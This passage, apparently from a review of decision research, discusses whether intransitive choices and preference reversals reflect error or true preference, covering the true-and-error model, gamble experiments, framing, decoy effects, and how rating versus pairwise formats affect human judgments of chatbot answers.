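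Birnbaum doubts that this worked. He compared the rounds of choices in their data and found that, for 15 of the 18 participants, rounds close together in time were more alike than rounds far apart. If the draws were independent, time should make no difference, and a result this lopsided would occur by chance about four times in a thousand. He also cites one of his earlier experiments, in which a few people followed one ranking perfectly for two or more rounds in a row and later followed the opposite ranking perfectly for several rounds. People who drew a new ranking at each choice would almost never do this.

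The assumption affects how a researcher interprets individual participants. One of the 18 participants chose in a cycle through four of the gambles in 12 of the 20 rounds, but the mixture test did not find this person's choice rates significantly intransitive. Birnbaum calculates that independent draws from transitive rankings would produce this cycle in at most 32% of rounds, so 12 or more out of 20 would be rare. He cautions, however, that he could have found such a pattern in any of five sets of four gambles.

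### The true-and-error model

Birnbaum's alternative, the *true-and-error model*, assumes that a person has one set of true preferences throughout a short session and that each answer has some chance of being an error. The true preferences may be transitive or cyclic, and they may differ between people or between one person's sessions. Errors are independent of one another, and the error rate can differ between pairs of options.

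An experimenter first has people judge every pair twice in a session, with other questions in between. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers A to B, and e the error rate for this pair. The person chooses A both times if they prefer A and make no errors, or prefer B and make two:

$$P(\text{A twice})=p(1-e)^2+(1-p)e^2 .$$

People who answer the same question twice change their answer with probability 2e(1 − e), whichever option they truly prefer, so we can estimate the error rate e from how often answers change, as in the retest formula. We can then use e and the share of people who chose A to calculate p, the share who truly prefer A.

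For three options, the experimenter looks at all the answers together. There are eight possible sets of true preferences, six of them rankings and two of them cycles. A session with three pairs, each judged twice, has 64 possible sets of answers. If $p_k$ is the probability of the k-th set of true preferences, and $m_{jk}$ is the number of answers about pair j (none, one or two) that contradict it, then

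$$P(\text{six answers})=\sum_{k=1}^{8}p_k\prod_{j=1}^{3}e_j^{\,m_{jk}}(1-e_j)^{2-m_{jk}} .$$

The experimenter finds the values of $p_k$ and $e_j$ that best predict how often each of the 64 sets occurred, and then fits the model again with the probabilities of both cycles fixed at zero. If the fit is much worse, error alone can't explain the cycles in the data.

The method works because people rarely repeat the same cycle by accident. At an error rate of 0.20, Ines produces some cycle in 16% of triples, but the same cycle twice in a row in only 1.7%. The annotator with the coverage rule repeats a cycle in 26%. Repetition also helps to find cyclic preferences in a crowd. If one annotator in ten had the coverage rule and the rest were like Ines, 4.2% of triples would contain the same cycle twice, more than double the rate from error alone. With a single pass, 19.6% of triples contained a cycle,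 compared with 16% from error alone.

Birnbaum gives an invented dataset on which the mixture bound and the true-and-error model disagree. In each of 200 rounds, a person compares three options in pairs, choosing A over B at a rate of 0.795, B over C at 0.600 and C over A at 0.405. These rates add up to 1.8, which is well within the mixture bound. But one cycle appears in 71 of the rounds, more often than any other pattern. The true-and-error model fits the data almost perfectly if the person has cyclic preferences in 66% of rounds and a transitive ranking in the other 34%, with error rates of about 0.2. The model cannot fit the data with transitive rankings alone.

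The model also makes a strong assumption, that people don't change their minds within a session, so it counts any change of mind as an error. If Nadia picked a new ranking before every choice, the model would describe her as having a true cycle and an error rate of one third. Regenwetter and colleagues find this kind of explanation unsatisfying when a person picks each option nearly half the time, because the error rate must then be close to 50%. Birnbaum's evidence that a person's answers are more alike when given close together makes his assumption the more plausible of the two, but preferences could still drift during a long session.

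### How often do true cycles occur?

Studies that correct for error in this way have found few cycles in choices between gambles like Tversky's. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) had 327 people judge each pair twice, with prizes 100 times larger than Tversky's. They estimated that about 1% of participants had truly cyclic preferences over the three gambles they analysed. Among the 183 most consistent people, 77% had the same transitive ranking and another 9% had its reverse.

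The evidence for the rule Tversky proposed is weaker than the evidence for the cycles. Under the rule, people compare gambles one attribute at a time, so an attribute that is the same in both should not affect the choice. In the same experiments, 95% of people preferred a gamble with prizes of $4.25 and $3.25 to one with prizes of $7.25 and $1.25 when both gave a 5% chance of the larger prize, but only 7% did when both gave a 95% chance. Birnbaum (2010) also found few people whose choices fitted any version of the rule. He suspects that Tversky's cycles, if real, came from a visual illusion. People who saw two slightly different discs as identical would have treated the chances they showed as equal, and otherwise weighed prizes and chances in the ordinary way.

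Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober concluded in 2014 that most people have transitive preferences, but that their answers vary for different reasons from person to person, so neither a model of fixed rankings with errors nor a model of changing rankings describes everyone.

Other gambles have produced more cycles. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2016) designed 11 sets of three gambles, each gamble with three equally likely prizes. In one set, the prizes were £15, £15 and £3 for X, £10 every time for Y, and £27, £5 and £5 for Z. X usually pays more than Y, Y usually pays more than Z, and Z pays more than X slightly more often than not. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna report that a cycle can be the most common pattern of choices in such a set, but most of the cycles ran in the opposite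 direction from the one they had designed the gambles to produce. Intransitive choices made up 18% of the total across all 11 sets, and 44% in the four sets with the most.

Those four sets had the highest rates partly by luck, so a retest should find fewer cycles. Birnbaum first gave them to 22 people, who answered each question 60 times over many sessions. One person consistently chose the option more likely to win, and six others had cyclic preferences in at least one set some of the time. The overall rate of cyclic preferences was 14%. In *Dominance and transitivity* (2023), he repeated the test with 220 students, who each answered every question four times in two short blocks.

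The students' first answers formed a cycle in 8.8% of cases. Errors at the estimated rates of 7% to 10% would produce cycles in roughly 8% of triples even if everyone had a transitive ranking. Students repeated the same cycle in both sets of answers in 41 of 1,760 cases (2.3%), and the model's estimate of the share of truly cyclic preferences was about 3%. Allowing errors to be more frequent in one direction than the other did not change the estimate. The 3% is significantly more than zero, but Birnbaum compares it to friction in a physics experiment, which is real but not a basis for a general theory.

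He isn't certain why the rate fell from 14% to 3%. The earlier sample was small, and several of its members began to choose in cycles only after many sessions. The later study also included extra questions in which one gamble was plainly better than the other, and these may have changed how people approached the rest.

### What response times add

Response times in choices between gambles may also carry information about preferences. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) sets out in general terms which hidden quantities, such as the strength of a preference, response times can reveal. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues apply the idea to transitivity. People tend to decide faster and make fewer errors when they have a stronger preference, so if cycles came mainly from error, they should contain some slow choices.

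The formal test checks whether, by every possible deadline, a person has chosen A over B at least as often as B over A. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that, if so, the person must prefer A to B under any model in which random disturbances average out to zero and stronger momentary preferences always lead to faster choices. The disturbances can otherwise have any distribution, which can differ between pairs. If the preferences that the test identifies form a cycle, no transitive model of this kind can explain the data.

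Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing datasets with gambles much like Tversky's. In the first, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the second, 30 people made 200 relevant choices each in a brain scanner. The test identified the preference in 57% of choices in the first dataset and 77% in the second. The researchers counted a possible cycle only if the test had identified the preference on every pair in it, which was the case for 21% of possible cycles in the first dataset and 54% in the second. For the average participant, 19.2% and 13.8% of these were truly intransitive. The typical cycle was a series of small trades, such as a slightly lower prize for a slightly better chance of winning, followed by one large trade back to the start.

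Different denominators explain part of the apparent contradiction between these results and Birnbaum's 3%. Birnbaum estimates how often preferences were cyclic among all the triples he tested. The 19.2% and 13.8% are shares of only those possible cycles in which the test could identify all the preferences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues identify roughly 4% of all possible cycles as intransitive in the larger dataset and 6% to 8% in the other. They regard their count as a lower bound, since some of the cycles they could not classify may also be intransitive.

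The two methods also treat chance differently. The theorem concerns a person's true probabilities and response times, which researchers must estimate from a limited number of choices. One participant in the scanner chose a $400 gamble over a $425 one 65% of the time, the $425 gamble over a $450 one 90% of the time, and the $450 gamble over the $400 one 60% of the time. All three preferences passed the test, so this counts as a true cycle. But 60% is only 12 choices out of 20, and an indifferent person would choose the $450 gamble at least that often in a quarter of experiments. Birnbaum looks for the same cycle twice and compares the number of repeats with the number that error would produce.

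Finally, the methods differ on people who switch between rankings. Birnbaum's model would classify Nadia as transitive if she kept one ranking per session. The response-time test pools all her choices on each pair, so it relies on their speed. Under her three rankings, A is one place above B twice and two places below B once. If she decides faster when two responses are further apart, her minority choices should be her fastest, and the test will correctly identify no preference. But if she took equally long whichever ranking she was using, the majority choice would lead by two to one at every deadline. The test would then indicate a cycle even though she had followed a transitive ranking every time. The link between strong preferences and fast choices is well established on average, but the theorem requires it to hold for every choice.

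The cycles in these datasets may still be real, and lotteries that differ by small steps may well produce more of them than Butler and Pogrebna's sets do. But the evidence that cycles are common depends on assumptions about speed that the true-and-error model doesn't need, while the evidence that they are rare assumes that preferences stay fixed within a session.

### From gambles to text

Tversky's second experiment is closer to an annotator's work. He asked 36 students to choose between college applicants, each with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. He then picked the 15 students whose choices best fitted his rule and made new applicants based on how large a difference in scores each student seemed to ignore. These students' choices were cyclic in 30.7% of triples, compared with the 19.9% he expected if their preferences were transitive but noisy. People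 can therefore produce more cycles than noise would explain even when they judge on behalf of an institution and no money is at stake. But he chose both the students and the applicants to produce cycles, so the result doesn't show how often cycles occur in ordinary judgments.

Tversky also showed that preferences can be cyclic even when people don't ignore small differences. Suppose a person compares two options on each attribute, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. With three or more attributes, the person's preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if every advantage is proportional to the difference in subjective value that produces it. An annotator who compares two responses on accuracy, tone and length, and gives large gaps in accuracy more than proportional weight, could therefore have cyclic preferences. An annotator who forms an overall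 impression of each response and compares the impressions could not have them. Tversky expected people to compare attribute by attribute when the display encourages it. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) compares theories in which people weigh all the attributes with theories in which they ignore some.

Tversky's gambles also show where cycles are likely. Each gamble had two attributes, and as one improved the other got worse. On one of them, the difference between successive gambles was small enough to overlook. Three responses of similar quality and steadily increasing length might have the same structure. Responses to a random prompt usually lack this structure, because a more accurate response is often clearer and more complete too, and then every sensible rule gives the same ranking.

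The rates found with gambles do not carry over to comparisons of responses. A gamble has two or three numbers that the experimenter controls, while a response has many unmeasured attributes. Birnbaum's students also had error rates of 7% to 10%, compared with 15% to 20% in the annotation studies by Abercrombie and colleagues and in the memory experiment. At the higher rates, error alone would produce roughly twice as many cycles. Annotators would also remember a distinctive paragraph more easily than a gamble, so they might repeat an answer from memory when asked again. Response times would be hard to interpret, because a choice may be slow only because one of the responses was long.

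Experiments on gambles also show that mistakes can be systematic. Birnbaum included questions in which one gamble was at least as good as the other whatever happened. In his 22-person study, two participants chose the worse gamble 60 times out of 60, although they were almost perfectly consistent and transitive on the other 720 questions. He suggests that they had learned to look for the safer gamble, because nearly every other question offered a safe option and a risky one. In the larger study, he estimated that 45% of the people who usually preferred a sure thing would truly choose $8 for certain over a gamble that paid $8, $9 or $10, compared with 3% of everyone else. Annotation projects often use questions with an obvious answer to catch careless workers, but a worker who fails them may be carefully applying the wrong rule.

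## What separates a preference reversal from a mistake?

Experiments on transitivity use the same kind of question throughout, but people's answers can also conflict when the method of asking changes. For example, someone may choose one option from a pair and then put a higher price on the other. A *preference reversal* is a systematic change of this kind. Any single case could be a mistake, so researchers look at how often people reverse in each direction.

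Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to produce reversals. Each pair had a "safe bet" with a good chance of a small win and a "long shot" with a worse chance of a larger one. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. In the main analysis, 173 students, who never actually played the bets, said which one they would rather play in each of six pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

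The students chose the safe bet 51% of the time but gave it the higher price only 12% of the time. When they had chosen the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot in 83% of cases. When they had chosen the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet in only 6% of cases. Indifference doesn't explain this gap, because the students also rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and their ratings for choices of the safe bet averaged 3.1 whether or not their prices later contradicted those choices.

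Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted this direction. They thought that people pricing a bet, unlike people choosing between two, start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not by enough. The long shot needs much more adjustment than the safe bet, so it ends up overpriced.

Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. The difference between the possible losses predicted how often people chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82), but the ratio of the prizes did not (−0.03). That ratio did predict how often people priced the long shot higher (0.55). Here, people named the most they would pay for a bet, and reversals were less lopsided than in the first experiment, at 51% after choosing the safe bet and 27% after choosing the long shot. Sellers in the first experiment priced long shots at $3.56 above their average value, while these buyers priced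 them at 4 cents below it.

In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money. After a student named a selling price, a roulette wheel determined an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the experimenter bought the bet for that amount, and otherwise the student played it. Under this rule, sellers do best by stating exactly what a bet is worth to them. The students answered everything three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round, but still reversed in 56% of cases after choosing the safe bet and 11% after choosing the long shot. An occasional slip can't explain the answers of one student, whose interview transcript Lichtenstein and Slovic released. The student had chosen the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but had priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

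### One preference, two error rates

Mistakes can also produce reversals mostly in one direction. Suppose everyone truly prefers the long shot and always gives it the higher price, but picks the wrong bet in 40% of choices. Reversals would then make up 40% of cases, all in the direction Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted.

They tested for this with what later researchers call the *two-error-rate model*. It assumes that a share p of people truly prefer the safe bet, whichever way the experimenter asks. People choose the wrong bet with probability r and price the wrong bet higher with probability s, and the two kinds of error are independent. Then

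$$P(\text{choose safe})=\tfrac12+(p-\tfrac12)(1-2r),$$

$$P(\text{price safe higher})=\tfrac12+(p-\tfrac12)(1-2s).$$

The first probability minus the second equals the rate of predicted reversals minus the rate of unpredicted ones, which is (1 − 2p)(r − s). Error can therefore make one kind of reversal more common than the other only if the two error rates differ and people's preferences aren't evenly split between the bets. If both error rates are below one half, errors can shrink a majority but can't turn it into a minority, so the two probabilities must lie on the same side of 50%.

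In the first experiment they lay on opposite sides, at 51% and 12%. To solve for p, let a be the share of cases in which a student chose the safe bet and priced it higher, b the share of predicted reversals, c the share of unpredicted reversals, and d the share in which the student favoured the long shot both times. The model implies

$$p(1-p)=\frac{ad-bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)} .$$

The data give 0.295, but p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits them. The other two experiments also gave values above 0.25. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore tested the nearest possible case, p = 0.5, in which both kinds of reversal should be equally common, and easily rejected it.

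Braga points out in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* that this tests only one value of p, and not the one that fits best. For the first experiment, the best fit has 12% of people preferring the safe bet, a 46% error rate in choosing and no errors in pricing. Braga rejects the model for all three experiments even with the best-fitting values, although the test overstates the certainty by treating several answers from one person as independent. The misfit is not large. In the first experiment, the model implies 55 unpredicted reversals out of 1,038 cases, and there were 32. The error rates are harder to believe, because students who described their preferences as fairly strong would have had to choose almost at random, yet make no mistakes in pricing, which seems the harder task.

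Braga also warns against judging reversals by the two conditional rates, such as 83% and 6%. Suppose people choose at random and, separately, price the safe bet higher 20% of the time. They will reverse after 80% of safe choices and 20% of long-shot choices, because they usually price the long shot higher. The two rates must add up to 100% in this example, while in most experiments they add up to between 70% and 90%. Still, the example shows that a large gap between the rates does not rule out noise.

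### Do incentives remove reversals?

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit preference reversal as evidence about economic behaviour. They listed 13 possible explanations, including that the experimenters were psychologists, whom participants might suspect of deceiving them. They designed new experiments with tighter controls and real payments and expected the effect to disappear, but it persisted. Participants who played for money reversed in 73% of cases after choosing the safe bet and 13% after choosing the long shot.

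Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013) fitted the two-error-rate model to this and other data in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*. They also ran new experiments in which some people only imagined the bets, while others saw each bet played out but received a flat fee whatever the result. The table compares their results with those from 1971.

| Data | Chose the safe bet | Priced the safe bet higher | Reversed after choosing the safe bet | Reversed after choosing the long shot | Does the model fit? |
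|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, selling prices, imaginary | 51% | 12% | 83% | 6% | No |
| 1971, buying prices, imaginary | 53% | 39% | 51% | 27% | No |
| 1971, selling prices, played for money | 57% | 30% | 56% | 11% | No |
| Pooled studies, imaginary | 52% | 32% | 59% | 21% | No |
| 2013, imaginary | 67% | 40% | 51% | 20% | No |
| 2013, played out but unpaid | 60% | 50% | 41% | 36% | Yes |
| Grether and Plott, paid | 36% | 18% | 73% | 13% | Yes |
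| Pooled studies, paid | 41% | 28% | 60% | 20% | Yes |

In the pooled studies, paid and unpaid participants had almost the same conditional rates of reversal, yet the model fits one group and not the other. The difference is in the majorities. In every dataset that the model can't fit, more than half of the choices favoured the safe bet and more than half of the prices favoured the long shot. Paid participants favoured the long shot both ways, so different error rates can account for the gap. (In the unpaid experiment with real draws, the share pricing the safe bet higher was just below half, close enough for the model to pass.)

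Berg and colleagues conclude that people with a reason to care about the bets have stable preferences and report them with random error. As they say, the model fits the paid data as well as any model could, but it has three free parameters and the data have only three independent proportions, so an exact fit is weak evidence for it. The estimates for the pooled paid studies are that 24% of people prefer the safe bet and that the error rate is 33% for choices and 9% for prices.

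Researchers can check those error rates by repeating questions. Schmidt and Hey (2004), in *Are Preference Reversals Errors?*, gave people the same risky problems on five occasions, three of them with choices. They classified a considerable fraction of reversals as pricing errors and found that errors in choosing played a minor role. The two-error-rate model can explain the paid data only if the opposite is true. The results also mean that random error causes many individual reversals, even if it can't account for their direction.

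*Preference Reversals and Induced Risk Preferences* gives stronger evidence, because Berg and colleagues controlled which bet was better. They paid participants through a second lottery that made either caution or risk-taking the best policy. When caution was best, people who chose the safe bet reversed 11% of the time, while the few who chose the long shot reversed 80% of the time. When risk-taking was best, the rates were 67% after choosing the safe bet and 32% after choosing the long shot. Errors should produce this pattern when people have a clear preference, because someone who picks the worse bet by mistake will usually still price the bets correctly, and so appear to reverse.

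### Intransitive choices or wrong prices?

A reversal that isn't a mistake could come from intransitive preferences. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $4, and $4 to the safe bet. They would honestly price the long shot above $4 and the safe bet below $4. Or their choices could all be transitive, and the method of asking distorted one or both prices.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, separated intransitive choices from mispricing by adding a sure amount of money to each pair of bets. They looked at predicted reversals in which the sure amount fell between the person's two prices. Suppose someone chose the safe bet over the long shot but priced the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $6, and the sure amount was $4. If the person took the long shot over $4 and $4 over the safe bet, the prices were right and the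 choices formed a cycle. If they took $4 over the long shot, they had overpriced the long shot. If they took the safe bet over $4, they had underpriced the safe bet.

Only 10% of these reversals came from intransitive choices. By this count, the other 90% depended on how people were asked for their preferences: 66% came from overpricing the long shot alone, 6% from underpricing the safe bet alone, and 18% from both.

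*Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2015) gives two reasons not to take these shares too literally. The payment scheme rewarded people only for ranking the bets correctly by price, so they had no particular reason to make each price accurate. The sure amounts were also fixed in advance. A person's preferences might be intransitive only when the sure amount is between, say, $4.50 and $5, and an offer of $4 would not reveal this.

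Random variation could also have produced some of the cycles, because it can produce more cycles in one direction than the other, as with Ines's slips. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine people who are indifferent between the two bets and value both at the same sum, but whose choices vary more when the long shot is involved. They choose a sum somewhat larger than that over the safe bet 93% of the time and over the long shot 73% of the time. The cycle that matches a typical preference reversal then has a probability of 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or 12.6%, compared with 2.6% for the opposite cycle.

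To avoid this problem, Loomes and Pogrebna estimated each bet's value from repeated choices. In their first experiment, 101 people chose between a 70% chance of £15 and each of nine sure amounts from £4 to £12, four times each. They did the same for a 30% chance of £40, and chose between the two bets themselves eight times. A bet's value was the sure amount at which a person would choose the bet half the time. These values mostly agreed with the direct choices, so most people's choices were consistent with one another, and the few remaining reversals were small. When the same people had to state prices, with an incentive to be honest, they overvalued every kind of bet and showed the usual strong pattern of reversals.

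### Wording, comparison and decoys

Changes in wording can have a similar effect even when people make a choice both times. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman told students about a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

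This is a *framing effect*, a change in judgment caused by a change in wording but not in substance. Error can't move a majority across 50%, so if both groups had the same mix of preferences, it could not have produced 72% in one and 22% in the other. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues replicated the effect across 36 samples, at about half its original size.

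The two versions may not have had the same substance. In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, Mandel (2014) argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which would make the certain option better in the first version than in the second. He found that the effect disappeared when the options said "exactly" 200 and "exactly" 400. If the students read the options this way, they were answering two different questions, and it was sensible to answer them differently.

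Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries but a torn cover. Students who saw both offered an average of $19 for the smaller one and $27 for the larger one. Students who saw only one offered $24 for the smaller and $20 for the larger.

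Hsee's explanation is that everyone knows a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number of entries has little influence until there is another dictionary to compare it with. Random error in the offers would make the averages less precise, but it would not systematically reverse their order. However, a comparison can draw attention to a difference that would hardly matter to someone who owned only one of the options, so the result doesn't show that the joint judgment is always better.

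An option that almost nobody wants can also affect the choice between two others. Suppose one restaurant has better food and another is closer. A *decoy* would be a third restaurant that is further away than the first and has slightly worse food, though still better than the second's. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, added such decoys to choices between products such as cars, beers and restaurants. The share of people choosing the option that was better than the decoy in every respect rose by about nine percentage points on average.

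Ordinary noise can't explain why adding a third option would increase another option's share of the votes. If each option's score varies at random but does not depend on what else is available, an option that comes top of three would also beat either of the others in a pair, so adding a third option can only take votes away from the first two. To represent the decoy effect, a model must let scores depend on the other options. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models an option's score as a fixed value plus an adjustment for each other option present, with further adjustments for combinations of options. A decoy raises the score of the option it resembles. If two options are tied, for example, adding 0.4 to the score of one raises its share of the votes between the two from 50% to 60%.

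The decoy effect is much less robust than the framing effect. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) found it when numbers described the options, but generally not when people saw pictures or experienced the options. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reported a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect requires people to be nearly indifferent between the original options and to notice that the decoy is worse than one of them. Both conditions are reasonable, but they make the effect a poor default explanation for inconsistent choices, especially between long passages of text.

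### Constructed or discovered?

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), argues that people often don't have a ready-made preference. They work one out when asked, and the method of asking affects which information they use. A choice and a price can then conflict without either being an error, because there was no earlier preference to misreport. Plott (1996) proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*, that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to think before they can act on them. On this view, the method of asking may bias inexperienced people's answers, but the bias should fade as they learn.

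The interviews after the third 1971 experiment fit the first view for some people. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the inconsistency to 11 students and urged them to change their answers. Six did so after a little persuasion. Three changed theirs only after the experimenters showed how someone could use their answers to take points from them repeatedly. A student with those answers would buy the long shot at a high price, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that back at a low price. Two refused to change anything. One student explained that a bet's worth changed when there was nothing to compare it with. But students may have changed their answers to please a persistent experimenter, so the nine changes are weak evidence that those students had discovered what they really wanted.

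Gambling experience does not eliminate preference reversals. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study in a Las Vegas casino and found reversals among its patrons, including for bets that lose money on average.

The best evidence for Plott's view comes from experiments in which people see the results of their decisions. In the new data from Berg and colleagues, playing out the bets reduced the gap between the two conditional reversal rates from 31 percentage points to 5, even though nobody's pay depended on the outcome. Each group had only about 140 cases, with several from each person, so the size of the change is uncertain. Cox and Grether (1996) found that the usual asymmetry faded within five rounds of a repeated auction, and Braga notes that other experiments with repetition and feedback have also produced roughly symmetric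 reversals.

However, people did not become much more consistent. Reversals occurred in 41% of cases when participants only imagined the bets and 39% when they saw them played out. Feedback seems to have removed much of the bias but left the noise, which helps when averaging many people's answers but not when relying on a single answer.

Repeated markets may also teach people to follow market prices rather than their own preferences. In *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found that bids moved towards the prices participants had seen in earlier rounds. If people do this, their answers can converge even if they have learned nothing about what a bet is worth to them.

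Neither view fits all the evidence. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants made choices that implied stable values, which would be surprising if they had invented a new preference for each question. But the same people stated prices that were too high despite a financial incentive to be honest, so the incentive alone did not help them report those values. Plott's hypothesis depends on feedback that people never get for many of their judgments. Someone who compares chatbot answers all day gets plenty of practice but rarely finds out whether the advice worked, for example whether the tenant got the deposit back.

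## Does the way of asking change judgments of model outputs?

Projects ask people to judge chatbot answers in different ways. Some have them score each response on its own, others have them pick from a pair, and forms differ in wording, layout and whether they allow ties. Several studies report that such differences change a large share of judgments. Most of this evidence shows only that judgments conflict, which random error would also cause. A preference reversal should also move judgments in a particular direction.

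### Ratings and pairwise comparisons

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested two feedback formats on responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early language model. In one, annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7. In the other, they saw two responses to the same instruction and picked the better one or called them equal. The team then converted the ratings into comparisons, so that a response with a 5 beats a response with a 4, and checked them against the direct comparisons. The two matched for only 40.6% of the 500 pairs that people judged.

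| | Pairwise: equal | Pairwise: response 1 | Pairwise: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: response 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: response 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement involves ties. In 45.0% of pairs, one format (ratings or pairwise comparison) gave a tie and the other gave a winner. In another 14.2%, the two formats favoured different responses. These reversals make up about a third of the 41.5% of pairs in which both formats gave a winner.

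The design of the forms explains many of the ties. Two responses tie on ratings whenever they get the same whole number, and about 80% of responses scored 5, 6 or 7. The pairwise form labelled its tie option "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". As one would expect, pairs that tied only in the ratings (27.5%) were more common than pairs that tied only in the pairwise comparison (17.5%). Someone who slightly prefers one of two good responses can give both a 6 and then pick the one they prefer, without contradicting themselves.

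The reversals are harder to dismiss, but different people used the two formats. Of the 26 annotators, 13 gave ratings and 13 made pairwise comparisons, and each result combined the answers of three people. A reversal may therefore reflect who answered rather than the format. Bansal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other sets of three annotators, and the result varied little. But they had only four annotators per item, so any two sets of three shared at least two people.

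A better test is how often people disagree when the format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues measured this for pairwise comparisons by checking the majority answer of three people against the answer of a fourth, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. The same scoring gives 63.1% agreement between the two formats (40.6% plus half of 45.0%), so changing both the format and the people produced no more disagreement than asking one more person did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a group of three should be more reliable than one person. Two groups using the same format would probably agree more than 62.7% of the time. The format may account for the gap between their agreement and 63.1%, but that gap is likely to be much smaller than 60%.

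The reversals split almost evenly, with 7.8% in one direction and 6.4% in the other, as they would if they came from error. If both groups had the same preferences and were equally error-prone, the retest formula would give an error rate of 0.22, not far above the 0.15 to 0.20 in the retest studies. But a systematic effect could also produce an even split, because "response 1" and "response 2" are arbitrary labels. If everyone favoured detail when rating and accuracy when choosing, the reversals would still split evenly, because the more detailed response would be response 1 about half the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic could detect a direction because they knew which bet was the safe one.

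A researcher would have to sort the responses by some attribute to find a direction here. Length doesn't seem to be the right one, since preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. Bansal and colleagues also asked annotators to explain their answers on 50 instructions. The paper's abstract reports that people rated denser responses higher but preferred accuracy when comparing pairs. But in one of the paper's examples, the people comparing the pair liked the denser response, while those giving ratings marked it down for being dense. Since the explanations point in both directions, they could be reasons that people found afterwards for noisy answers.

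The reversals were also more common when the responses were close in quality. When the ratings favoured one response, the average gap between them was 1.58 points if the pairwise comparison agreed and 1.28 if it favoured the other response. People make more errors on close pairs, but the format may also sway them more easily. In a further test, annotators rated both responses on one screen, and the results differed from the separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs, so switching from ratings to choices can't be the whole explanation. Seeing the responses side by side may matter, as it did with Hsee's dictionaries, or ratings may be this noisy in any format.

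The evidence for a real effect of format is better at a later stage, when people judge responses picked by reward models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise comparisons, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People then judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. In each judging format, the reward model trained on that format raised the win rate more. When people made pairwise comparisons, the gain was 11.2 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.3 for the one trained on ratings. When people gave ratings, the gain was 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings.

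Independent errors in the training labels and the final judgments would not produce this pattern. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the human results alone could be due to chance. But the pattern recurred with GPT-3.5 as the judge, with a different type of reward model, and when the team converted the ratings into comparisons before training. Ratings and comparisons probably reward slightly different qualities, though the 60% figure is a poor measure of how much they differ.

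### Comparing answers to different prompts

Annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) asked people and ChatGPT to compare answers to two different prompts and say which one better answered its own prompt. One comparison paired advice about a dog that keeps scratching with a reply to a request for chili recipes.

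Some of these comparisons paired a response that had beaten another response to its own prompt with one that had lost to another response to its own prompt. The earlier winner won again only about half the time, tied in 28% of cases and lost in 19%. The researchers concluded that people's preferences depend on the context of the comparison.

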